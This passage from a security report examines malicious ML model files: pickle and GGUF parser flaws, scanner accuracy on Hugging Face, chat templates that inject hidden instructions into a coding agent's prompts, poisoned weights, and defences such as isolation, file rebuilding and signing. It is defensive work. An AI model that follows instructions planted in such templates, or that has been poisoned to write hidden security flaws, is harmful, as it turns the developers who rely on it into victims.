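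The researchers did not take the token. To test whether an attacker could tamper with other people's conversions, they built a similar program in their own Hugging Face account rather than using the live service. A function they replaced in that program stayed replaced after they reloaded the page. On the real service, an attacker might have used this to alter the weights of every model that users converted afterwards. The altered models would still have been valid safetensors files and passed all of the loader's checks.

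Owners had good reason to accept the account's proposals, which offered them a safer file. By then, SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in one widely downloaded Google model, but warned that the two companies' other converted models might be at risk. To check for tampering, an owner can repeat the conversion on an isolated computer and compare the tensor values, which conversion shouldn't change.

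HiddenLayer told Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close or protect the service, but it does not report what Hugging Face did. The finding dates from when the hub had about 500,000 models, roughly a quarter of today's number, so it does not show how the service works now. If the service still exists and runs the same script with PyTorch 2.6 or later, the restricted loading mode should block an ordinary malicious pickle, unless the script turns that mode off.

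## Why loader behaviour is rarely checked

Security researchers have examined the GGUF and safetensors parsers many times, and companies have paid for some of that work. Chat templates, the libraries that act on a model's metadata, and less common file formats have received much less attention.

### Audits, bounties and outside research

The 2023 safetensors audit was paid work, and outside researchers such as Archibald have examined llama.cpp's GGUF parser since at least January 2024.

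Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, examined more than llama.cpp's parser. They concentrated on three places where llama.cpp receives outside data or calls: Android apps that use it, web requests to its server, and GGUF metadata.

Researchers can also earn money by reporting such flaws. *llama.cpp / GGML — Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, the anonymous crash report on Hugging Face, mentions a $1,500 bounty for flaws in ggml on the bug-reporting site huntr. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and passes them to developers, reported a flaw in llama.cpp on 22 May 2026. The Initiative gave the maintainers until 19 September to publish a fix, according to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026).

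The crash report describes the simple test that found the problem, which changed one to six random bytes in a valid GGUF file and loaded the result, 500 times. The parser properly rejected most of the damaged files. The report also lists three recent findings by other people in the code that reads GGUF files, so this code does get attention.

Reports don't always lead to fixes. After almost six months, the project closed Tokarev and Itach's report of one integer overflow without fixing it. The pair also spent months asking MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, for identifiers before they turned to VulnCheck. Many companies rely on CVE numbers to learn that their software has a known flaw, so a delay like this can leave them unaware of it.

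### Templates, metadata and less common formats

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned template that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The security pages in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* cover malware, pickle files, leaked passwords and keys, and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, but none is about templates. An outside project found the five malicious GGUF models of November 2026. All five were still online on 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).

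llama.cpp's template engine also has a lower priority than its parser. llama.cpp's security policy lists the folders for which the project accepts vulnerability reports, and the list leaves out `common`, which contains the code that parses templates. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* describes a flaw there that lets a malformed template trigger an assertion. The policy asks people to report problems outside the listed folders as ordinary public issues. Someone did so in this case, but the project had not responded when the CVE record appeared.

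The code that acts on metadata is harder to audit because it is spread over many libraries. The safetensors auditors examined one small library and a few related scripts, not every program that reads its output. The Hydra flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo probably lasted about five years. Scanning the files is also difficult, because a class name in a configuration is valid text, and whether it is dangerous depends on which library reads it.

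Among the less common formats, `.keras` had no CVEs and Skops had one before Digregorio and colleagues examined them. The researchers then found six flaws by reading the two libraries' source code, so the earlier lack of CVEs is more likely to mean that few people had looked than that the formats were secure.

Of the five model hubs examined in one study, only Hugging Face documents any scanning of models. Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub document none, although PyTorch Hub downloads and runs Python code from a model's GitHub repository.

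Attack methods can also get more attention than ways of detecting them. In *Bleeding Llama*, msuiche recalls that after Cyera disclosed the Ollama flaw that exposes memory, someone complained that everyone was publishing demonstrations of the attack and nobody was building proper detection. This is one person's impression.

### What Hugging Face's scanners inspect

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository whenever the owner changes something or someone visits the repository's page. A scan can take a few minutes, and the file has no badge until it finishes. A missing badge can also mean that the scan failed. If a scanner flags a file as unsafe, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation. The documentation does not mention blocking the download.

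The hub shows results from four tools:

- ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for known malware.
- Picklescan lists the functions and classes that a pickle imports and marks the suspicious ones.
- Guardian, from Protect AI, compares files with a catalogue of threats for particular frameworks and formats.
- JFrog's scanner looks for code in a model file and then tries to judge whether the code is malicious.

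According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI, bug hunters help extend Guardian's catalogue. For example, after the first Keras flaw found by Digregorio and colleagues became public, Hugging Face announced new Guardian rules and cited that flaw. Such rules can only come after someone has found and reported a problem.

Code in a model file is often harmless, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes, so JFrog's second step is meant to reduce false alarms. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

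The most detailed scan totals are in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, which covers the period up to April 2025. By then Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, equal to about 3.7% of the number of repositories, with an average of nearly seven issues per affected model. Hugging Face has since more than doubled in size, to 3.27 million public model repositories in Düzgün's November 2026 count, so these totals are now mainly of historical interest.

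Palo Alto Networks, which has since bought Protect AI, gives no comparable breakdown on its current product page, *Prisma AIRS*. The company mentions "millions of scanned models" there and claims that the product covers more than 35 file types and 25 categories of threat, but these figures don't measure how often the product is right.

### Denylists, allowlists and machine learning

Picklescan searches a pickle for instructions that import something and compares each imported name with a denylist of dangerous functions. It doesn't check what the file does with those functions. Python's `getattr`, for example, reads an attribute of an object. An attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function, but the files where Hugging Face's Transformers library saves training settings also use it. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) estimates that about 98% of the pickle files flagged as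 unsafe on the hub are harmless.

Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past denylists, because no list can include every dangerous function in every Python library.

Trail of Bits, which audited safetensors, makes a tool called Fickling that uses an allowlist instead. Fickling's developers examined the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and allowed only functions and classes that cannot run code, read or change attributes, fetch other Python objects, or load further serialized data. A program can also apply the list while loading a file, which makes the tool a restricted loader.

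Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* reports that, in the developers' own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. The developers made the malicious files by adding payloads to clean ones. The clean files came from public repositories on the same hub as the files used to build Fickling's allowlist, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for unusual models.

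SafePickle uses machine learning. It reads a pickle's instructions without running them and calculates how much of the file each type of instruction makes up. If instruction i appears nᵢ times, its share is

fᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

A file with 200 instructions, ten of them REDUCE, has a REDUCE share of 0.05. A classifier compares these shares with patterns learned from malicious and harmless examples. The best version was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

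This method ignores function names, so it doesn't need a list of them. It detected all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues had rebuilt from earlier research on evading scanners. But one added call barely changes the shares in a checkpoint that already contains hundreds of calls. SafePickle may therefore do worse on an altered copy of a full model than on a small file that contains little besides the attack.

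Ohayon and colleagues measured error rates on two collections of files, one they had gathered from Hugging Face and one that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall.

| Tool | Malicious files caught, first collection | Harmless files flagged, first collection | Malicious files caught, PickleBall collection | Harmless files flagged, PickleBall collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan (denylist) | 97.5% | 100% | 97.2% | 7.5% |
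| Fickling | 57.1% | 14.3% | 88.2% | 42.9% |
| SafePickle (machine learning) | 87.5% | 3.1% | 93.0% | 39.2% |
| PickleBall (allowlist per library) | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 20.2% |

Picklescan's false-alarm rate ranges from 7.5% to 100%, so the result depends heavily on which harmless files the researchers chose. The first collection probably contains many harmless files that use functions on picklescan's list. SafePickle's good result on that collection comes from a small test, in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. When the researchers trained SafePickle on the first collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it flagged almost two in five harmless files.

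The SafePickle paper nevertheless claims that SafePickle beats PickleBall on the second collection, with an F1 score of 81.22% against 76.09%. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The claim doesn't fit the other figures, because PickleBall caught more malicious files and flagged fewer harmless ones, so its F1 score should be higher if both tools faced the same files. The researchers probably calculated the two scores differently. Picklescan also caught more malicious files than SafePickle and flagged fewer harmless ones.

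Fickling did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Ohayon and colleagues appear to have counted warnings from its general code analysis instead of using its allowlist, so their figures are poor evidence against the allowlist. Their ModelScan results are also puzzling. They report that it flagged every harmless file in PickleBall's collection, while Kellas and colleagues found it accepted nearly all of them.

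### A test of the hub's scanners

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face with 11 files, after getting the company's permission. Seven would open a command shell when loaded, and the other four were harmless. The harmful files included demonstrations of the six flaws the researchers had found in Keras and Skops, which had been public for several weeks. The researchers did not try to disguise the code.

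The table leaves out ClamAV and Picklescan, which flagged nothing. This is unsurprising for ClamAV, a general antivirus program. Picklescan classed every file as "not a pickle", although one of them was, because it relied on the file's name instead of its contents.

| File | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: function in place of a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
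| Keras: misuse of Keras's own functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras: harmful Lambda layer, HDF5 format | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras: harmful Lambda layer, `.keras` format | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops: unchecked attribute | Yes | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Skops: misleading function name | Yes | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
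| Skops: pickle in place of a Skops file | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras: harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 format | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| Keras: harmless Lambda layer, `.keras` format | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| Keras: no Lambda layer, HDF5 format | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Keras: no Lambda layer, `.keras` format | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

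The two harmful Skops files were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face itself introduced Skops in 2022 as a secure way to share models. Protect AI's tool reported "No issue" when it couldn't check the file, and Hugging Face treated the absence of a warning as a good result.

The two harmless Keras files labelled "Unsafe" contained a Lambda layer that did nothing. Protect AI's rule reacts to any Lambda layer, whatever it contains. JFrog's scanner reported malicious code in both files, even though its second step is meant to prevent such errors. Protect AI's tool also flagged the harmless layer in a `.keras` file as suspicious but reported no issue with the harmful one.

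Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any scanner. This helped with the first Keras flaw, which only Protect AI's tool caught, and with the harmful Lambda layers, which only JFrog's caught. But a false alarm from one tool is also enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe.

Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and the companies may have improved them since. But the test shows that a "Safe" label can mean no scanner could interpret the file.

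### How much users trust the labels

Digregorio and colleagues' survey suggests that many users would take such a label at face value. The results cover only the 53 respondents, out of 62 who completed the survey, who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. The researchers didn't tell participants that the survey was about security, so that participants would raise the subject only if it concerned them.

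Participants' average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 with Keras's safe mode on, and from 5.9 to 7.0 with PyTorch's weights-only mode on. The PyTorch setting also reduced the number of people worried about code execution from 28 to 13. With Keras's safe mode on, only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity were still worried about it. Thirty-nine of the 53 participants (73.6%) also said they would feel more comfortable loading models from hubs that scan them, such as Hugging Face.

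Statistical tests indicate that the changes in comfort are unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The survey also measured only how people felt, and someone who feels more comfortable with a scanned model may still check it carefully.

### Library, hub or user

llama.cpp's developers accept responsibility for flaws in parts of their own code, such as the model loader and the GGUF parser. Reports about the server also count, unless the flaw only allows denial of service.

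The llama.cpp developers leave users to protect themselves from untrusted models, on the grounds that there are "no reliable methods to detect malicious models". This is reasonable for a team of volunteers, who can't inspect millions of files. But many people use llama.cpp inside another program, such as LM Studio, and have probably never seen llama.cpp's security policy.

Hugging Face scans files, but the repository's owner decides whether to remove a flagged file, and the user decides whether to load it. The company does disable repositories that it knows to be malicious, as it did in November 2026, but it can do so only after someone has recognised the attack.

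Fogel and colleagues reported the problem of poisoned templates to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither accepted responsibility, so it falls almost entirely on the user.

A fairer division would reflect what each party can do. A library's developers can check a value before acting on it, which protects every program that uses the library. A hub can examine a file once for everyone who downloads it, and say clearly when it couldn't. Users know what is on their computers and can decide how much of it a model's software may reach, but few can judge the contents of a model file.

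### Documented and plausible causes

Some reasons for the gaps are documented. Scanners look for threats that someone has already defined, in formats they support, which is why the Skops files passed. Projects and platforms have also explicitly excluded some problems, such as those in templates for Hugging Face and those in code outside the listed folders for llama.cpp. Responsibility is also divided, so each party can point to another that is supposed to do the checking.

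Another plausible but untested explanation is that maintainers lack the time to sort through reports. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that language models have made potential flaws easy to find, and that the hard part is now working out which ones are real. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the programming language Go and is writing about open-source software in general. The argument would fit llama.cpp, whose volunteers refuse reports written entirely by AI, but it doesn't prove that overload caused them to close any particular report.

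Researchers may also focus on parsers because bugs there are more likely to be rewarded. A file that crashes a program is easy to demonstrate, and the developers can fix the bug. A malicious template may use the template language as designed, so a researcher who reports one may be told that there is no vulnerability, as Fogel and colleagues were.

Defenders may concentrate on pickle because most known attacks use it. Ohayon and colleagues cite a figure that 95% of malicious models on Hugging Face are pickle-based. Starting with the most common attack makes sense, but the figure partly reflects where people have looked, since scanners designed for pickles will mostly find malicious pickles. The first scan to look for real attacks in every GGUF template on Hugging Face found some.

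## What limits the harm a malicious model file can do

A model file does nothing until a program interprets it. Even a complete trojan inside the file is inert if every program that opens the file ignores those bytes. An attacker is therefore limited to what the program does by design, what its bugs make possible, and what people or AI agents do with its output.

The table compares the main mechanisms by these limits. A session here is one run of the program that loads the model.

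| Mechanism | What interprets the bytes | What that interpreter can reach | When it acts | What else the attacker needs | Does the effect outlast the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function call in an unrestricted pickle | Python's pickle machine | Everything the process can | During loading | Nothing | Yes, if the code changes files or installs a program |
| Pickle in a restricted loader | A pickle machine with an allowlist | The listed functions and classes | During loading | A bug in the loader, or a harmful use of a listed function | Only if that succeeds |
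| False size in a GGUF file | llama.cpp's parser and model code | The process's memory, and at worst everything the process can | During loading, or when the engine uses the tensor | For code execution, a way past randomized addresses and non-executable memory | Not after a crash, but possibly after code execution |
| Template that escapes its engine | Jinja2 without a sandbox | Everything the process can | During loading or at the first prompt | A program that leaves out the sandbox | Yes, as with pickle |
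| Template that adds instructions | Any template engine, then the model | The prompt | At every request, or when a trigger appears | A model that obeys, and a person or agent who acts on the reply | Yes, until someone replaces the template, and the agent's actions remain |
| Bytes after the last GGUF tensor | Nothing | Nothing | Never by themselves | Something that extracts and starts them | They stay in the file |
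| Class name in configuration or metadata | The library that builds the model | Everything the process can | While the library builds the model | A library that accepts any name, or a user who allows remote code | Yes, as with pickle |
| Poisoned weights, in any format | The inference engine, as numbers | The model's output | Whenever the model runs | A person or agent who acts on the output | Yes, for as long as anyone uses the model |

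The same file can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. A template that attacks Python's internals fails in llama.cpp, but Transformers renders templates with the original Python version of Jinja2 (Random Chaos, *GGUF Bundles Models Well, But Tool Grammars and Think Tokens Are Missing*). In September 2026, Sun announced in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* that Transformers can run GGUF files efficiently, so a file that a company tested in llama.cpp may later have its template rendered in Python. Transformers uses a sandbox, but other Python programs may not.

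Newer engine versions also use more of the file. According to Random Chaos, GGUF metadata can now set the order of the steps the engine uses to pick each token. This is a small addition, but an assessment of what a file can influence is valid only for the engine version it was based on.

The Mir2k attack on Hugging Face depended heavily on the user. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the attacker rewrote the templates twice on 26 November. The first version of the command looked for the model at a fixed path in the Downloads folder, so it would have failed for anyone who kept models elsewhere. The second searched the user's whole profile. Once running, the trojan no longer needed the model file, because it set up a scheduled task that restarted it every ten minutes.

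Restricted loading is the best-measured defence against malicious model files, with measurements that include the PickleBall tests by Kellas and colleagues. Controls outside the loader have hardly been measured, so the argument for them depends mostly on how the known attacks work.

### Isolating the process

Isolating the loader limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. An isolated loader runs with few permissions, usually in a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the host computer's kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker inside it normally needs another flaw to reach the host.

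A loader has to read the model and perhaps write some temporary files, but it doesn't need access to the user's documents, browser profile or startup settings. If an administrator runs the loader in a virtual machine with a read-only model folder and discards the machine after use, a scheduled task like the Mir2k trojan's is deleted along with the machine.

Most of the known payloads also needed a network connection. Reverse shells have to reach the attacker's computer, and the pickles that Rapid7 found had to download their trojan, so neither works on a machine without outgoing connections. Blocking only some connections protects much less. ThreatRoundup reports that the ARTEX agent's models sent stolen credentials to Hugging Face itself, so a firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would have let them through. A company can prevent this by downloading the model on one machine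 and loading it on another that has no network access.

The same separation keeps credentials away from the loader, since loading a local file requires none. If the download requires a hub token, only the downloading machine needs it.

No published test seems to have measured how much harm such limits prevent. Their main drawback is the work of setting them up, moving large files between machines and finding out why a legitimate program no longer starts.

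#### Graphics processors

A process that uses a graphics processor is less isolated because it has to communicate with the processor's driver. Drivers are large, run partly with the kernel's privileges and accept complicated requests from any program that uses the processor. A container normally uses the host's driver, so a flaw in it may let an attacker escape the container. An administrator can assign the whole processor to one virtual machine, which keeps the driver inside that machine, but other machines then usually can't use the processor.

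Parsing a model file doesn't require a graphics processor, so a company can inspect an unknown file on a machine without one and provide the processor only after the file passes. This doesn't protect against a flaw that appears only when the engine runs the model.

#### Agent tools

Isolating the inference engine does little against a template that adds instructions, because the harmful part is the model's reply, which has to leave the isolated process. Even if the engine can't access a developer's files, the agent that receives its replies often can.

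The isolation therefore has to include the agent's tools. ThreatRoundup advises users not to give local agents command-line access on a machine with their real accounts, and to use a disposable virtual machine instead. But a coding agent is of little use without source code, a way to run tests and usually some software packages. A model with hidden instructions could misuse any of these, and isolation can only limit how many it can reach.

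### Parsers in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go prevent ordinary code from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved, and from using memory after freeing it. Such errors caused most of the serious flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parser.

Early versions of safetensors and llama.cpp both had an unchecked multiplication. In safetensors' Rust parser it could stop the program with an error, while in llama.cpp it let a file overwrite memory. This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of how much a parser can limit the harm.

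A memory-safe parser can still run out of memory or time. ggml's Python GGUF reader can spend more than a minute on a malicious file of about 10 megabytes that contains ten million tiny array elements. Programmers can also turn off memory safety for part of the code, as Ollama's developers did with `unsafe.Slice`.

Memory safety does not prevent harmful behaviour that the program allows. Python is memory-safe, yet its pickle module calls whatever function a file names. The Hydra flaws in NVIDIA's, Salesforce's and Apple's libraries were also in Python code.

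Rewriting a parser takes developers time and may introduce new errors. It also covers only the first stage of loading. Two of llama.cpp's flaws were in the vocabulary code and in the processing of tensors, which both run after the parser has finished. Checking each file with a separate memory-safe tool before llama.cpp opens it takes less work. The two programs may interpret an unusual file differently, though, so the tool should reject anything ambiguous.

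### Rebuilding the file from its declared contents

A GGUF file can contain bytes that its header doesn't account for. A rebuilding tool removes them by reading the metadata and tensor table and copying only the contents they declare into a new file with fresh padding. Security teams use the same technique, known as content disarm and reconstruction, on office documents.

gguf-radar, the scanner from the Malspark project, can also rebuild files. Düzgün reports that it cleans four hiding places without changing the weights, including the two that the November attackers used, the template and the space after the last tensor. Local Model Watch describes further places from Malspark's laboratory tests:

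- A file can set a very large alignment. If the tables end at byte 1,000 and the alignment is 4,194,304, the tensor data starts at byte 4,194,304, which leaves room for 4,193,304 hidden bytes in the padding.
- An attacker can append a ZIP archive of Python code. llama.cpp still loads the file as a model, while Python can import the code from the same file.
- Some blocks of quantized weights have room for data that doesn't affect the model.

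The last of these works because of how the Q8_0 number format stores weights. It groups them into blocks of 32. Each block has one scale, d, and 32 small whole numbers, q₁ to q₃₂, of one byte each. The engine calculates each weight as

wᵢ = d × qᵢ

If a block's scale, d, is zero, all 32 of its weights are zero whatever its other numbers are, so the block has 32 bytes of free space. The 11.47-megabyte Mir2k trojan would need about 358,000 such blocks, or 11.5 million weights, which is roughly 0.13% of the weights in a 9-billion-weight model. A tool can clean these blocks by setting the unused numbers to zero, which doesn't change any weights.

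A tool that keeps a model's weights unchanged also keeps anything harmful in them. EvilModel, a 2021 project that Düzgün cites, hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights. Such a tool would preserve this malware, although something else would still have to extract and start it. The tool would also preserve poisoned weights, which work without being extracted.

A malicious template may survive too if the tool's rules don't recognise it. Replacing the template is safer than trying to judge it. ggml's Python tools include *gguf-new-metadata*, which writes a GGUF file with new metadata. Debian's manual page for the program lists options for supplying another template and for removing individual metadata entries.

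The evidence that gguf-radar works comes from Malspark, which made it. The tool also has to parse the untrusted file, so it should run in an isolated process like any other loader. Rebuilding a file copies the whole model, which takes time and disk space. It also changes the file's hash, so any signature on the original no longer matches. A company therefore has to verify the signature before rebuilding the file and record the new hash afterward.

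Hubs and engines could make part of this work unnecessary. According to Local Model Watch, Malspark's findings suggest that they should reject files with data after the last tensor, as the safetensors loader does, and strictly check the padding.

### Pinned hashes and signatures

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file will almost certainly change the number. A company pins a model by recording the hash of the version it has checked and refusing any file with a different hash. KIberblick recommends also recording the commit that identifies the version on the hub, distributing that exact file through an internal registry, and checking every new version.

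Pinning a Mir2k model on 24 November would have kept out the malicious template that arrived two days later, but the pinned file would already have contained the trojan. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a pinned hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was pinned, but not whether the file was correct when it was pinned.

Pinning takes little work. The computer has to read the file once to calculate the hash, and somebody has to decide when to accept an update. The hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a model on a hub may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it.

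#### How OpenSSF model signing works

A digital signature addresses this problem by tying the files to a key or an identity that the hub doesn't control. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of its signing tool in April 2025. The tool works with models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). The group then published a specification, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented that June.

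The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists their names and hashes in a manifest. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The recipient's tool checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If someone has altered the template, a configuration file or a weight, the comparison fails.

The signer can use an ordinary private key, a company certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that checks the signer's login with a provider such as GitHub and issues a certificate that expires within minutes. A signer who uses Sigstore therefore has no long-term key to protect.

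#### Adoption in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In a July 2026 podcast, OpenSSF (2026) listed NVIDIA and the model hub Kaggle as early successes and spoke of a "path to PyTorch", which suggests that PyTorch had not yet adopted the format. Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process and into machine-learning frameworks, so that developers wouldn't have to change their code. Sigstore still labelled the signing tool an early, "alpha" release in *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

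Signing by large publishers does little for people who download GGUF files from volunteers. Converting a model to GGUF changes its bytes, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover the result. A provenance attestation, which is a signed statement about where a file came from, could fill this gap by identifying the original model and the program that converted it. OpenSSF has started a group on the provenance of models throughout their lifecycle, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*.

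#### Origin and harmlessness

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or identity signed exactly these files. The owner of the Mir2k account could have validly signed both models, including the trojan. A signature is useful only if the recipient knows whose it should be and has a reason to trust that signer.

Attackers can also misuse a trusted identity. A package registry gives a release uploaded with a stolen token the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Sigstore's short-lived certificates are meant to limit the damage from such a theft, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that defeated this protection and let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

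There seem to be no figures on how many attacks model signing has stopped. Signing takes little computing time, but publishers must manage identities or keys, and recipients must write rules about which signers to accept for which models. Recipients may also need other rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster of servers that rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence. A company could enforce a rule about templates at the same point.

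### Taking in a GGUF model for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to run a coding agent on its own server. The model's developer publishes only safetensors weights, but the company's engineers find an 18-gigabyte GGUF conversion by a volunteer. They could convert the original weights themselves so they wouldn't have to trust the volunteer, but they prefer the volunteer's version because other users have already tested it on similar hardware.

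An engineer downloads a volunteer's model file from one fixed commit and records its SHA-256 hash. The volunteer hasn't signed the file, and Hugging Face's virus scan doesn't help because it covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick.

The engineer copies the file to a disposable virtual machine without a network connection, graphics processor or credentials. A memory-safe tool with time and memory limits reads the header and calculates where the last tensor should end. If the tool finds impossible sizes or another 11 megabytes of data after that point, the company rejects the file and looks for another source, because there is no legitimate reason for a converted file to contain either.

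Suppose the file passes these checks, but the volunteer has added a trigger to the template. A comparison with the original developer's template would show the extra lines. The engineer could also use *ggufdoctor*, a tool that renders the template for a fixed set of conversations in two template engines and reports where the prompts differ from the original model's. It would expose an instruction that appears in every prompt, but could miss one whose trigger isn't in the test conversations. The engineer doesn't rely on either result, so the company rebuilds the file with the original developer's template, signs the new version with its own key and puts it in an internal registry.

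The server runs a current version of llama.cpp in an isolated process and accepts only models the company has signed. The process can read the model but not change it, and it can't connect to the internet.

The agent's tools run in a separate virtual machine, which contains a copy of one code repository. Its access token only allows it to propose changes to that repository. It can fetch software packages only from the company's own mirror, so a hidden instruction to download a script from a stranger's website, as in the timdedid models, would fail. A developer reviews each proposed change before it becomes part of the product.

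| Mechanism | Controls that meet it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| False size in the header | Memory-safe check, current llama.cpp, isolated process | An unknown flaw in llama.cpp or in the graphics driver |
| Template that escapes its engine | Replaced template, isolated process | A malicious template from the original developer |
| Template that adds instructions | Replaced template, limits on the agent's tools | The same, within the limits on the tools |
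| Bytes outside the declared contents | Length check, rebuilding | Data hidden in the weights, which needs another program to extract it |
| Model changed after the check | Company's signature, read-only storage | Theft of the company's signing key |
| Pickle or a class name in a configuration file | None needed, since the company takes only the GGUF file and llama.cpp builds the model from built-in code | The risk returns if someone adds files from the volunteer's repository |
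| Poisoned weights | Limits on the agent's tools, code review | Harmful code that the reviewer accepts |

Poisoned weights are the hardest risk to reduce. The volunteer might have trained the model to write a subtle security flaw into programs that handle passwords. The file would have a correct header, a clean template and no spare bytes, and the company would have signed it. The virtual machine would keep the agent away from other systems, but the flawed code would leave in the proposed change, which is the output the company wants. Only the reviewer, or a test that happens to cover that part of the program, could then stop it. The company could have avoided this attack by converting the original developer's weights, though it would still have to trust that developer.
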